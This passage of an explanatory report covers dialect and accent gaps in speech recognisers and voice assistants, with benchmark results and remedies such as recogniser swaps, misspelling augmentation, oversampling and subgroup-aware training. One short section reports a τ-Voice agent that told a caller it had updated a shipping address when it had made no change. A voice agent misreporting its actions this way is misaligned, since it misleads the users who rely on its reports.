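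The newest large audit has much better coverage of dialects. For *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a team from several universities and companies collected conversations from YouTube and had people transcribe them. It includes ten hours for each of six English accents and six Chinese dialects, and 20 hours for each of seven Arabic-speaking countries. These are some of the error rates in percent, counted in words for English and Arabic and in characters for Chinese:

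| Recogniser | Scottish English | Saudi Arabic | Moroccan Arabic | Cantonese | Wu (Shanghai area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 28.2 | 20.1 | 56.6 | 11.8 | 33.7 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 31.3 | 16.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 85.2 |
| Google Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34.4 | 20.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 72.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 43.6 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 19.3 | 74.6 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 24.3 | 16.6 | 51.3 | 7.9 | 24.6 |

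Comparisons within a column are reliable because every recogniser transcribed the same recordings. The choice of recogniser makes a very large difference for Wu. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose recognisers have the lowest error rates for all six Chinese dialects.

Comparisons across a row are less reliable because one set of videos may be noisier than another. Twelve of the 15 recognisers tested on accented English did worst on the Scottish recordings, but Tu and colleagues have no matching set of standard British conversations, so we can't calculate a gap. A short command to a nearby phone should also be easier to recognise than people talking over each other on YouTube.

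### How recognition errors affect the result

Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) measured how much speech recognition errors affect question answering in *SD-QA*. They recorded 255 people from 24 places asking questions in five languages. Google's recogniser transcribed the questions, and a question-answering model based on mBERT picked the passage containing the answer. Speakers of a language all read the same questions, so differences in results between places mainly reflect accents and recording conditions.

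The table gives the average WER for each language and the model's F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it picks the right passage:

| Language and number of varieties | WER | F1 with the correct text | F1 with the transcript | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (11) | 11.4 | 53.4 | 51.7 | 1.7 |
| Bengali (2) | about 27 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 0.8 |
| Korean (2) | 26.3 | 54.9 | 48.2 | 6.7 |
| Arabic (7) | 36.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 0.8 |
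| Kiswahili (2) | 37.5 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 12.3 |

Arabic and Kiswahili have nearly the same WER, but recognition errors lower scores by 12 points for Kiswahili speakers and by less than one point for Arabic speakers. The Arabic errors probably affected endings and spellings more than the words that identify the topic.

Within a language, too, a large gap in WER can come with a small gap in F1. In Kiswahili, the WER was 42.3% for Tanzanians and 32.6% for Kenyans, but F1 was 56.3 and 57.5. Both groups got much worse answers than they would have with correct transcripts, but the additional errors in the Tanzanian transcripts lowered F1 only slightly more.

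Faisal and colleagues report that varieties with a higher WER generally get worse answers. The evidence from Bengali, Korean and Kiswahili is weak because each has only two varieties, and a rank correlation between two varieties is always 1 or −1 unless they tie. Arabic has seven varieties, but its correlation is a weak −0.25 on a related task in which the model had to find the exact answer. English is the only language with good evidence for the pattern.

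The English results also show that a local setting can make performance worse. For speakers from northern India, Google's Indian English recogniser had a WER of 17.3%, compared with 14.0% for its American one. F1 was lower too, at 48.8 versus 50.2.

An intent classifier often needs only one keyword, so it may tolerate even more errors. The size of a WER gap is therefore a poor predictor of how many more requests will fail.

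### Assistants built on large language models

Many newer assistants use a large language model to choose actions, instead of a classifier with a fixed list of intents. Some of these models process a transcript, while others process the audio directly. Public dialect tests of these models mostly measure comprehension or performance on whole tasks.

Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PolySpeech-100*, played spoken passages to 22 systems and asked multiple-choice questions about them. The test covers 19 Chinese regional varieties, from Tianjin Mandarin to Cantonese. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

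| System | Input to the language model | Ten major languages | Chinese dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Audio | 94.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-Audio-mini | Audio | 83.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR and Qwen2.5 | Transcript | 81.8 | 72.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5 | Transcript | 83.7 | 62.6 |

Qwen2.5-Omni and the Whisper cascade are about equally good on the major languages, but the cascade is 16 points worse on the dialects. This resembles the Bavarian result, where cascades also lost most of their accuracy on dialect. Replacing Whisper with Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser better suited to Chinese dialects, recovers ten of the 16 points. Yang and colleagues argue that transcription discards useful cues such as intonation, but given this recovery, that can't be the main reason for the gap. GPT-Audio-mini takes audio directly and still does worse than either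 cascade on the dialects.

The dialect recordings are synthetic: a language model rewrote the standard text in dialect, and a speech synthesiser read it out. The team then replaced or removed recordings that recognisers, including Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, transcribed with high error rates. This catches bad synthesis, but it could also remove dialect speech that those recognisers transcribe badly, so the real gap for the cascades could be larger. On a sample of human recordings, the models' results correlated well with those on synthetic speech (0.83).

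Other tests suggest that regional accents are much less of a problem for these models than dialects. In *VCB Bench* (2025), a Beijing accent didn't lower Qwen2.5-Omni's score, and a Tianjin accent didn't lower the score of Baichuan-Audio, another Chinese model. Both cities are in the north, where local speech is close to standard Mandarin. In *TELEVAL* (2025), which tests comprehension of Chinese dialects, GPT-4o Audio's scores ranged from 2.6 to 38.7 depending on the dialect.

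Voice agents have to complete a whole task, such as exchanging an order. In *τ-Voice*, accents hurt xAI's agent more than Google's or OpenAI's, lowering its success on retail tasks from 48% to 30%. With 114 tasks, this 18-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's 11-point drop could be due to chance.

Those agents are also out of date. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents from the same three companies, and xAI's agent completed an average of 75% of tasks across six languages. The paper compared languages rather than regional accents. One simulated Hindi caller mixes in English and another uses Urdu-influenced Hindi, but the published results combine the two.

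Simulated callers may also be a poor substitute for real dialect speakers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents, not specifically voice assistants, with real people in the United States. The agents succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Simulated users predicted the agents' success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a benchmark that relies on simulation could miss part of the gap.

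### Does the language model repair a bad transcript?

A language model can sometimes work out what a user said from a garbled transcript. If the transcript is "set a lamb for seven", "alarm" is an easy guess. But the model can also turn an unclear request into a plausible one that the user never made.

The cascades in PolySpeech-100 offer some evidence on repair. Yang and colleagues combined two recognisers with four language models. If a better language model repaired the transcripts, it should narrow the gap between the major languages and the Chinese dialects. These are the gaps in percentage points:

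| Language model | Accuracy on major languages with Whisper (%) | Gap with Whisper | Gap with Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 83.7 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 | 80.2 | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 62.7 | 15.9 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 7.7 |

The better language models have wider gaps, partly because the weaker ones have less accuracy to lose. The better recogniser roughly halves the gap for all four models. These models are small, so a larger one might correct more recognition errors, but the passages give a model far more context than a short command does.

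Asking the models to reason before answering didn't help much either. It lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the dialects by ten points and changed the accuracy of three other audio models by less than two.

Guessing is harder to measure, but *τ-Voice* describes an agent that told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address", when it had made no change. Two raters examined 48 failures on tasks that most agents could complete only without noise, accents and interruptions. They blamed 16 on transcription, 16 on faulty reasoning and six on invented information. They didn't separate the effect of accents from that of noise.

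A voice agent can fail at a task even when the transcript is correct. In Ray and colleagues' Mandarin calls, agents sometimes couldn't find a customer's account because they confused the family name with the given name, even though the caller had spelled the name correctly. Exact account lookup succeeded in 81% to 85% of English calls but only 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls.

A tester could measure guessing by sorting an assistant's responses to unclear dialect requests into correct actions, wrong actions and clarifying questions. If two assistants each get 80% right, one that asks about the other 20% is much safer than one that acts on a guess. *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) includes a related test of whether models infer different meanings from similar short utterances in different accents.

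### Which dialects Apple and Amazon support

Apple and Amazon list languages and national varieties, but almost no regional dialects. Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability* lists Siri's "richer language understanding" for nine national varieties of English, for German in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and for Italian in Italy and Switzerland. Apple also uses the label "German (Switzerland)" for its writing tools, so it probably means the standard German used there, not Swiss German. Scottish English appears only among the voices that can read text aloud.

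Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, supports fewer languages so far. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* dates the general English release to 14 September 2026 and the other five languages to October. German and Italian weren't among them. In June, Apple (2026) had no timeline for releasing Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, so a Bavarian with an iPhone may not be able to use it in any language.

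For Alexa, Amazon's *AVS for International* lists one variety each of German and Italian but several of English, including English "with an Australian or Indian accent". The only Arabic variety it lists is Saudi.

Alexa+, the newer version built on large language models, is available in Germany, Austria and Italy. Amazon says it uses "accent-neutral speech representations" and "regional embeddings" to help Alexa+ understand customers around the world, but gives no accuracy figures. As a German example, it says Alexa+ recognizes three regional words for bread rolls, "Brötchen", "Schrippen" and "Semmeln". This doesn't show whether Alexa+ can understand a Bavarian sentence such as "Is es heid koid?", because someone can say "Semmeln" in an otherwise standard German sentence.

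## Reducing the gap

Several ways to reduce a dialect gap need no labelled dialect requests. A developer should try these first, because a small team has few dialect requests, and they are more useful for testing than for training.

### Replacing the recogniser

In a cascaded system, the quickest change is to use a different speech recogniser. The developer transcribes the same recordings with several recognisers, passes each set of transcripts to the existing classifier and compares the intent accuracies, without retraining any of the models.

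In the Bavarian experiments by Blaschke and colleagues, replacing Whisper base with Whisper large-v3 raised average intent accuracy from 46.5% to 61.4% on Bavarian and from 72.8% to 80.8% on Standard German, which narrowed the dialect gap from 26 points to 19. The larger model's encoder has about 32 times as many parameters, so it needs more compute to run. Large-v3-turbo, which has fewer of the layers that produce the transcript, was as accurate as large-v3 on both varieties.

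The gain depends on how well the recogniser normalises the dialect. With Swiss German, the classifier did almost as well on the best transcripts as on the original Standard German text, but with Bavarian most of the gap remained. Blaschke and colleagues used every recogniser as released. Fine-tuning one on Bavarian speech with Standard German transcripts might help, but a team would first have to collect such recordings.

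### Switching to a speech-only classifier

A team that has recordings of requests in the standard language can train a classifier directly on the sound. With Whisper large-v3, this raised accuracy on Bavarian by another 11 points, to 72.5%, probably because sound preserves similarities between words that a bad transcript loses. Accuracy on Standard German changed little. Compared with the average cascade using the same recogniser, it rose by about two points on xSID and fell by less than one on MASSIVE.

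This remedy needs more data than the first. Blaschke and colleagues trained on 2,468 recorded requests, whereas a text classifier needs only written ones. They also found speech encoders more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, so teams may need extra time for tuning.

The speech-only systems identify only the intent. An assistant would still need a transcript, or another model, to find out details such as what time to set an alarm for. A team could take the intent from the speech-only system and the details from a cascade, but the assistant would still get many times and names wrong for Bavarian speakers.

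### Misspelling the training data

Some dialect spellings reach the classifier because people type them or because the speech recogniser writes words as they sound. An easy way to prepare a text classifier for these spellings is to add spelling mistakes to its standard training data.

For the Norwegian competition, Blaschke and colleagues started with about 43,000 English requests machine-translated into Bokmål. A script then altered 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in each request by deleting a letter from each word, inserting a random one, or both. The German word "Wecker", for example, might become "Weker" or "Weckper". The classifier then has to learn to rely on more than exact spellings.

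With the best noise level for each encoder, intent accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.4% for NorBERT, from 96.3% to 97.5% for ScandiBERT and from 96.7% to 97.5% for mDeBERTa. These gains remove about a quarter to a third of the errors. They are probably slightly inflated, because the best level for each encoder is known only from the test results. The figures are averages over Bokmål and ten dialect translations, so they don't show the effect on the standard variety alone.

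German dialects have much more room for improvement. According to *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (2023), this noise brought intent accuracy on Swiss German and South Tyrolean very close to accuracy on Standard German. A noise level of 100% gave the best average across languages. *BERTwich* (2023) also reports gains on both dialects, with no loss on Standard German.

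Random misspellings can't teach a classifier dialect vocabulary, since they are unlikely to turn "nutzen" into "bruched". All three studies tested written requests, so the benefit for a cascade of speech recogniser and classifier is unknown. It is probably small if the recogniser already outputs standard German.

### Learning from other dialect text

A developer may have dialect text that contains no requests, such as Wikipedia articles. An auxiliary task is an extra exercise that lets a model learn from such text. Krückl and colleagues tried three with Bavarian: finding names of people and places in about 9,000 sentences, labelling the grammar of 975 sentences, and filling in blanks in about 1,500. They trained mDeBERTa on these tasks either before the English requests or at the same time. These are some of the results, averaged over the three Bavarian versions of xSID:

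| Training | Intent accuracy on Bavarian (%) |
|---|---|
| Requests only | 73.5 |
| Blanks, then requests | 71.8 |
| Grammar, then requests | 73.8 |
| Grammar and requests together | 48.9 |
| Names, then requests | 76.5 |
| Names and blanks together, then requests | 78.6 |

The best combination gained 5.1 points. It also gained 6.7 to 7.9 points on the requests that Bavarians had invented and on the translated MASSIVE requests, so the improvement isn't limited to one test set. Its score for details rose more, by 8.4 points.

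However, every combination lowered accuracy on Standard German, in the worst case from 97.9% to 89.8%. The combinations that lowered it most also lowered accuracy on Bavarian, so a developer would have no reason to choose them. The loss might be smaller with Standard German training requests, which Krückl and colleagues didn't have. The names task also needed thousands of labelled Bavarian sentences, and a team that can label that many might do better to label dialect requests instead.

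The Norwegian results are even weaker. With the translated Bokmål requests, tasks involving grammar or names raised ScandiBERT's intent accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Training it to identify dialects and intents together lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

### Reading text as images

Some text models take an image of the sentence as input instead of subword tokens, so a changed letter alters only a small part of the input. Krückl and colleagues cite work by Muñoz-Ortiz, Blaschke and Plank in which image input improved the transfer of intent classification from Standard German to dialects. The method needs no dialect requests for training, but the developer has to replace the whole encoder, so deliberately misspelling the training data is easier to try first.

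### Training on dialect requests

A classifier can learn words and grammar from real dialect requests that it can't learn from random misspellings. A team can collect these requests by describing a situation to dialect speakers, such as needing to wake up early, then recording what each person says and labeling the intent. Written requests cost less to collect, and the Norwegian competition gives some idea of how much they help.

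Blaschke and colleagues trained mDeBERTa on 2,970 Norwegian requests, nearly all in dialect, taken from 11 translations of the same 300 English originals. The model identified 93.4% of the test intents, compared with 92.4% when trained on 43,000 English requests and 96.7% when trained on translations of those requests into Bokmål, the standard variety.

The dialect requests were much more useful for details, with a score of 83.2 compared with 55.2 for the Bokmål translations. The automatic translation had often attached the labels for details to the wrong words, a problem the dialect requests didn't have.

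The same team also combined a small dialect set with a large English one by layer swapping. They took the mDeBERTa model trained on English requests and replaced the first two of its 12 layers, along with its subword vectors, with those of the model trained on Norwegian. The combined model reached 96.4% on intents and 84.9 on details, better than either original model. Adding misspellings to the Bokmål requests gave slightly higher intent accuracy than layer swapping without using any dialect data, so layer swapping is mainly worth trying if details are the problem.

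A team can also generate dialect requests. Krückl and colleagues note that the top systems in the 2024 Arabic competition all used training requests translated into the test dialects. These systems also combined several models, so their scores don't isolate the effect of translation.

For speech, a developer could have a synthetic voice read the translated requests. The voice may caricature the dialect by exaggerating a few well-known features or mixing forms from different places. A classifier trained on such recordings could then do well on the synthetic voice but poorly on real speakers. Before using the recordings, a team should ask dialect speakers to judge a sample, and it should test the classifier only on human recordings. It also needs permission from the people whose voices it copies. Blaschke and colleagues, for example, prohibit using the xSID-audio recordings for speech synthesis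 or voice cloning.

### Giving a weak group a larger share of the data

If a dialect makes up a tiny part of the training data, a developer can increase its share, which is called oversampling. Dheram and colleagues tried this at Amazon with the ZIP codes where the recogniser did worst, raising their share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%. A more accurate recogniser transcribed the additional recordings, so the team needed no human transcripts.

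Before the change, word error rate (WER) was 56.3% higher in the badly served ZIP codes than elsewhere, and afterwards it was 46.2% higher. In relative terms, WER fell by 5% in the badly served ZIP codes and rose by 1.6% in the others. Without that rise, the gap would have been 48.5%, so about a fifth of the reduction came from worse recognition elsewhere. The experiment measured only speech recognition, and ZIP codes are a rough substitute for dialect, so the results don't show how many more dialect requests an assistant would understand.

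Dheram and colleagues got better results by giving the recogniser an extra input that showed which group of ZIP codes a recording came from. This reduced the gap to 38.5% and lowered WER in the badly served places by 10%, with the same small loss elsewhere. Combining the two methods brought no further gain. The researchers suspect that the ZIP codes were misleading, since most of the additional recordings didn't sound like the badly served group.

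Misidentifying a speaker's dialect is a larger risk for an assistant with a separate model for each dialect. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are in dialect. A dialect model raises accuracy on those requests from 70% to 80%, but it gets only 75% of standard requests right, compared with 90% for the general model. If the program that chooses between the models is right 90% of the time, it sends 90 dialect requests and 90 standard requests to the dialect model. Compared with using the general model for every request, dialect speakers get nine more correct responses and standard speakers get 13 or 14 fewer.

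A single model trained on both varieties avoids this problem. Letting users choose their dialect also helps, but only if the dialect setting works better for them. Google's Indian English setting did not work better for speakers from northern India.

### Acquiring data for the worst subgroups

Oversampling starts with a group the developer already knows about. Koudounas and colleagues instead used a program to find the subgroups with the lowest accuracy, then looked for more recordings from those subgroups. They trained a model on 80% of the training data, identified its two worst subgroups, added the matching recordings from the other 20%, and retrained the model.

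This took only 226 extra recordings for Fluent Speech Commands and 154 for ITALIC. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 96.6% on Fluent Speech Commands and from 73.8% to 77.4% on ITALIC. The gap between overall accuracy and the worst subgroup's accuracy fell from 70.1 to 40.6 points on the first dataset and from 47.6 to 31.8 points on the second.

Adding all of the roughly 4,600 spare recordings for Fluent Speech Commands raised accuracy to only 93.4%. Surprisingly, adding a small selection of them raised it more, possibly because the difficult recordings have less influence when thousands of easy ones are added with them.

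To use this method for dialect, a company would have to know which recordings are in dialect. That raises a privacy problem because a dialect can reveal where someone grew up and sometimes their ethnicity, which customers may not want a company to store.

Koudounas and colleagues tested a way to choose useful new recordings without labels describing the speakers. They used labels such as age and gender only on the original data, to find the subgroups on which the intent classifier performed worst. To choose the new recordings, they trained a second model to recognise speech from these subgroups by its sound, speaking rate and pauses, and by the intent classifier's uncertainty.

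On Fluent Speech Commands, 223 recordings chosen this way, without personal labels, reduced the share of wrong intents from 8.4% to 5.2%. Selecting with the labels reduced it to 4.5%. On ITALIC, 725 recordings reduced the share from 26.2% to 21.9% without the labels and to 21.1% with them. The difference was less than one percentage point on both datasets. But Koudounas and colleagues warn that the method may miss groups that are very rare in the original training data, and dialect speakers are often one of those groups.

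### Giving weak subgroups more weight in training

When new recordings are too expensive, a developer can change how the model learns from the existing ones. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Normally every recording counts equally. Koudounas and colleagues give some recordings extra weight, in a procedure they call divergence-aware regularisation:

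1. After each pass through the training data, a program measures the subgroup divergence of every sufficiently large subgroup on separate validation recordings.
2. It finds all the subgroups to which each training recording belongs and takes the largest divergence among them, ignoring the sign.
3. In the next pass, the recording's weight is 0.7 plus 0.3 times that divergence, written as a fraction.

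A recording from a subgroup 50 points below average gets a weight of 0.85, and one whose subgroups are all average gets 0.7. The procedure counts only the size of the difference from average, not its direction, so recordings from unusually easy subgroups also get extra weight.

A related method adds altered copies of recordings from the subgroups where the classifier does worst, for example at a different speed or pitch or with background noise. This takes little effort, but the copies contain no new dialect, since changing the speed of "heute" doesn't turn it into "heid".

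### CLUES

CLUES, a third method from the same group, changes the vectors that the encoder produces. It uses contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of some recordings closer together and pushes others apart. The total loss is

*L* = *L*(intent) + λ₁*L*(task) + λ₂*L*(subgroup) + λ₃*L*(error)

*L*(intent) is the usual loss for wrong labels. The task term brings recordings with the same intent together and separates different intents. The subgroup term does the same with subgroups, so recordings of men speaking fast, for example, end up near each other. Within each subgroup, the error term separates the recordings the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The three λs set how much each term counts, and developers choose them using validation data.

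Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Divergence-aware Approaches to Mitigate Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, compare these methods on the full training sets. Accuracy is in percent and the worst subgroup's shortfall is in points:

| Method | Fluent Speech Commands: accuracy | Shortfall | ITALIC: accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 93.4 | 53.2 | 75.7 | 47.5 |
| Altered copies | 98.5 | 27.5 | 78.0 | 30.5 |
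| Extra weight | 98.5 | 24.5 | 78.1 | 30.1 |
| CLUES | 98.8 | 17.6 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

CLUES cut the worst subgroup's shortfall by 66.9% on Fluent Speech Commands. On ITALIC it cut the shortfall by only 15.5%, while extra weight cut it by 37%. Koudounas and colleagues call CLUES the most effective method, but on ITALIC it was best only in overall accuracy. Intent accuracy in ITALIC's worst subgroup was about 39% with CLUES and about 48% with extra weight.

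Even this ranking is uncertain, because a subgroup can be as small as 3% of ITALIC's test recordings, or about 43. If the worst subgroups are that small, a nine-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

None of these figures measures improvement for dialect speakers. The subgroups combine traits such as gender, speaking rate and intent. On ITALIC, they include men whose recordings contain long silences, and long cooking requests with many pauses. None of the worst subgroups that Koudounas and colleagues list for either dataset is defined by region or dialect, so narrowing the gap for these subgroups may not help speakers with a Sicilian accent.

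A developer could use dialect as a subgroup label with any of these methods, but only if the training data contains enough dialect recordings. Giving a subgroup extra weight would also require enough dialect recordings in the validation data.

### A worked choice with 500 recorded requests

Suppose a team has a cascaded assistant for Standard German and has recorded 500 Bavarian requests. It should hold out about 400 for the final test and use the other 100 to compare remedies. If accuracy is around 70%, the 95% margin of error is 9 points with 100 test requests, 6.4 with 200 and 4.5 with 400. Testing on all 500 would reduce it only to 4 and leave none for comparing remedies. The 100 requests are more useful for comparisons than for training at first, because with ten intents they would provide only ten training examples per intent.

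The team should split the recordings so that no speaker appears in both parts. If several people recorded the same request, all versions should go into the same part. For a given number of recordings, having more speakers makes the test more informative. If 40 people record ten test requests each and the within-speaker correlation is 0.05, the 400 recordings give about as much information as 276 independent ones. If four people record 100 each, the equivalent is only about 67. To measure the dialect gap, the team should also ask the same people to record the test requests in Standard German.

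I would start by running the 100 requests through three or four recognisers and reading the transcripts. If most transcripts are good German but the intents are wrong, the classifier needs improving. If keywords like "Wecker" are missing, a better recogniser or a speech-only classifier is more promising.

The next step is to train a speech-only classifier on recorded Standard German requests, since this type of classifier gave the highest accuracy on spoken Bavarian in the xSID-audio tests. If the team has no such recordings, or many users type their requests, it should add misspellings to the text classifier's training data instead. CLUES and extra weight can wait until the team has far more dialect recordings.

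With 100 requests, the team can rule out a remedy that does much worse, but it can't reliably distinguish two remedies that differ by five points. The team should pick one remedy, compare it once with the current system on the 400 held-out requests, and check both on the usual Standard German test.

The team should then count the requests that only one of the two systems gets right. If the new system corrects 60 of the old one's errors and makes 30 new ones, the gain is 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 4.6. The margin is somewhat larger if a few speakers supplied most of the requests, but a gain of this size is good evidence of an improvement. If the new system corrects 40 errors and makes 30 new ones, the gain is 2.5 points with a margin of about 4.1, and the team needs more recordings to tell whether the change helps.
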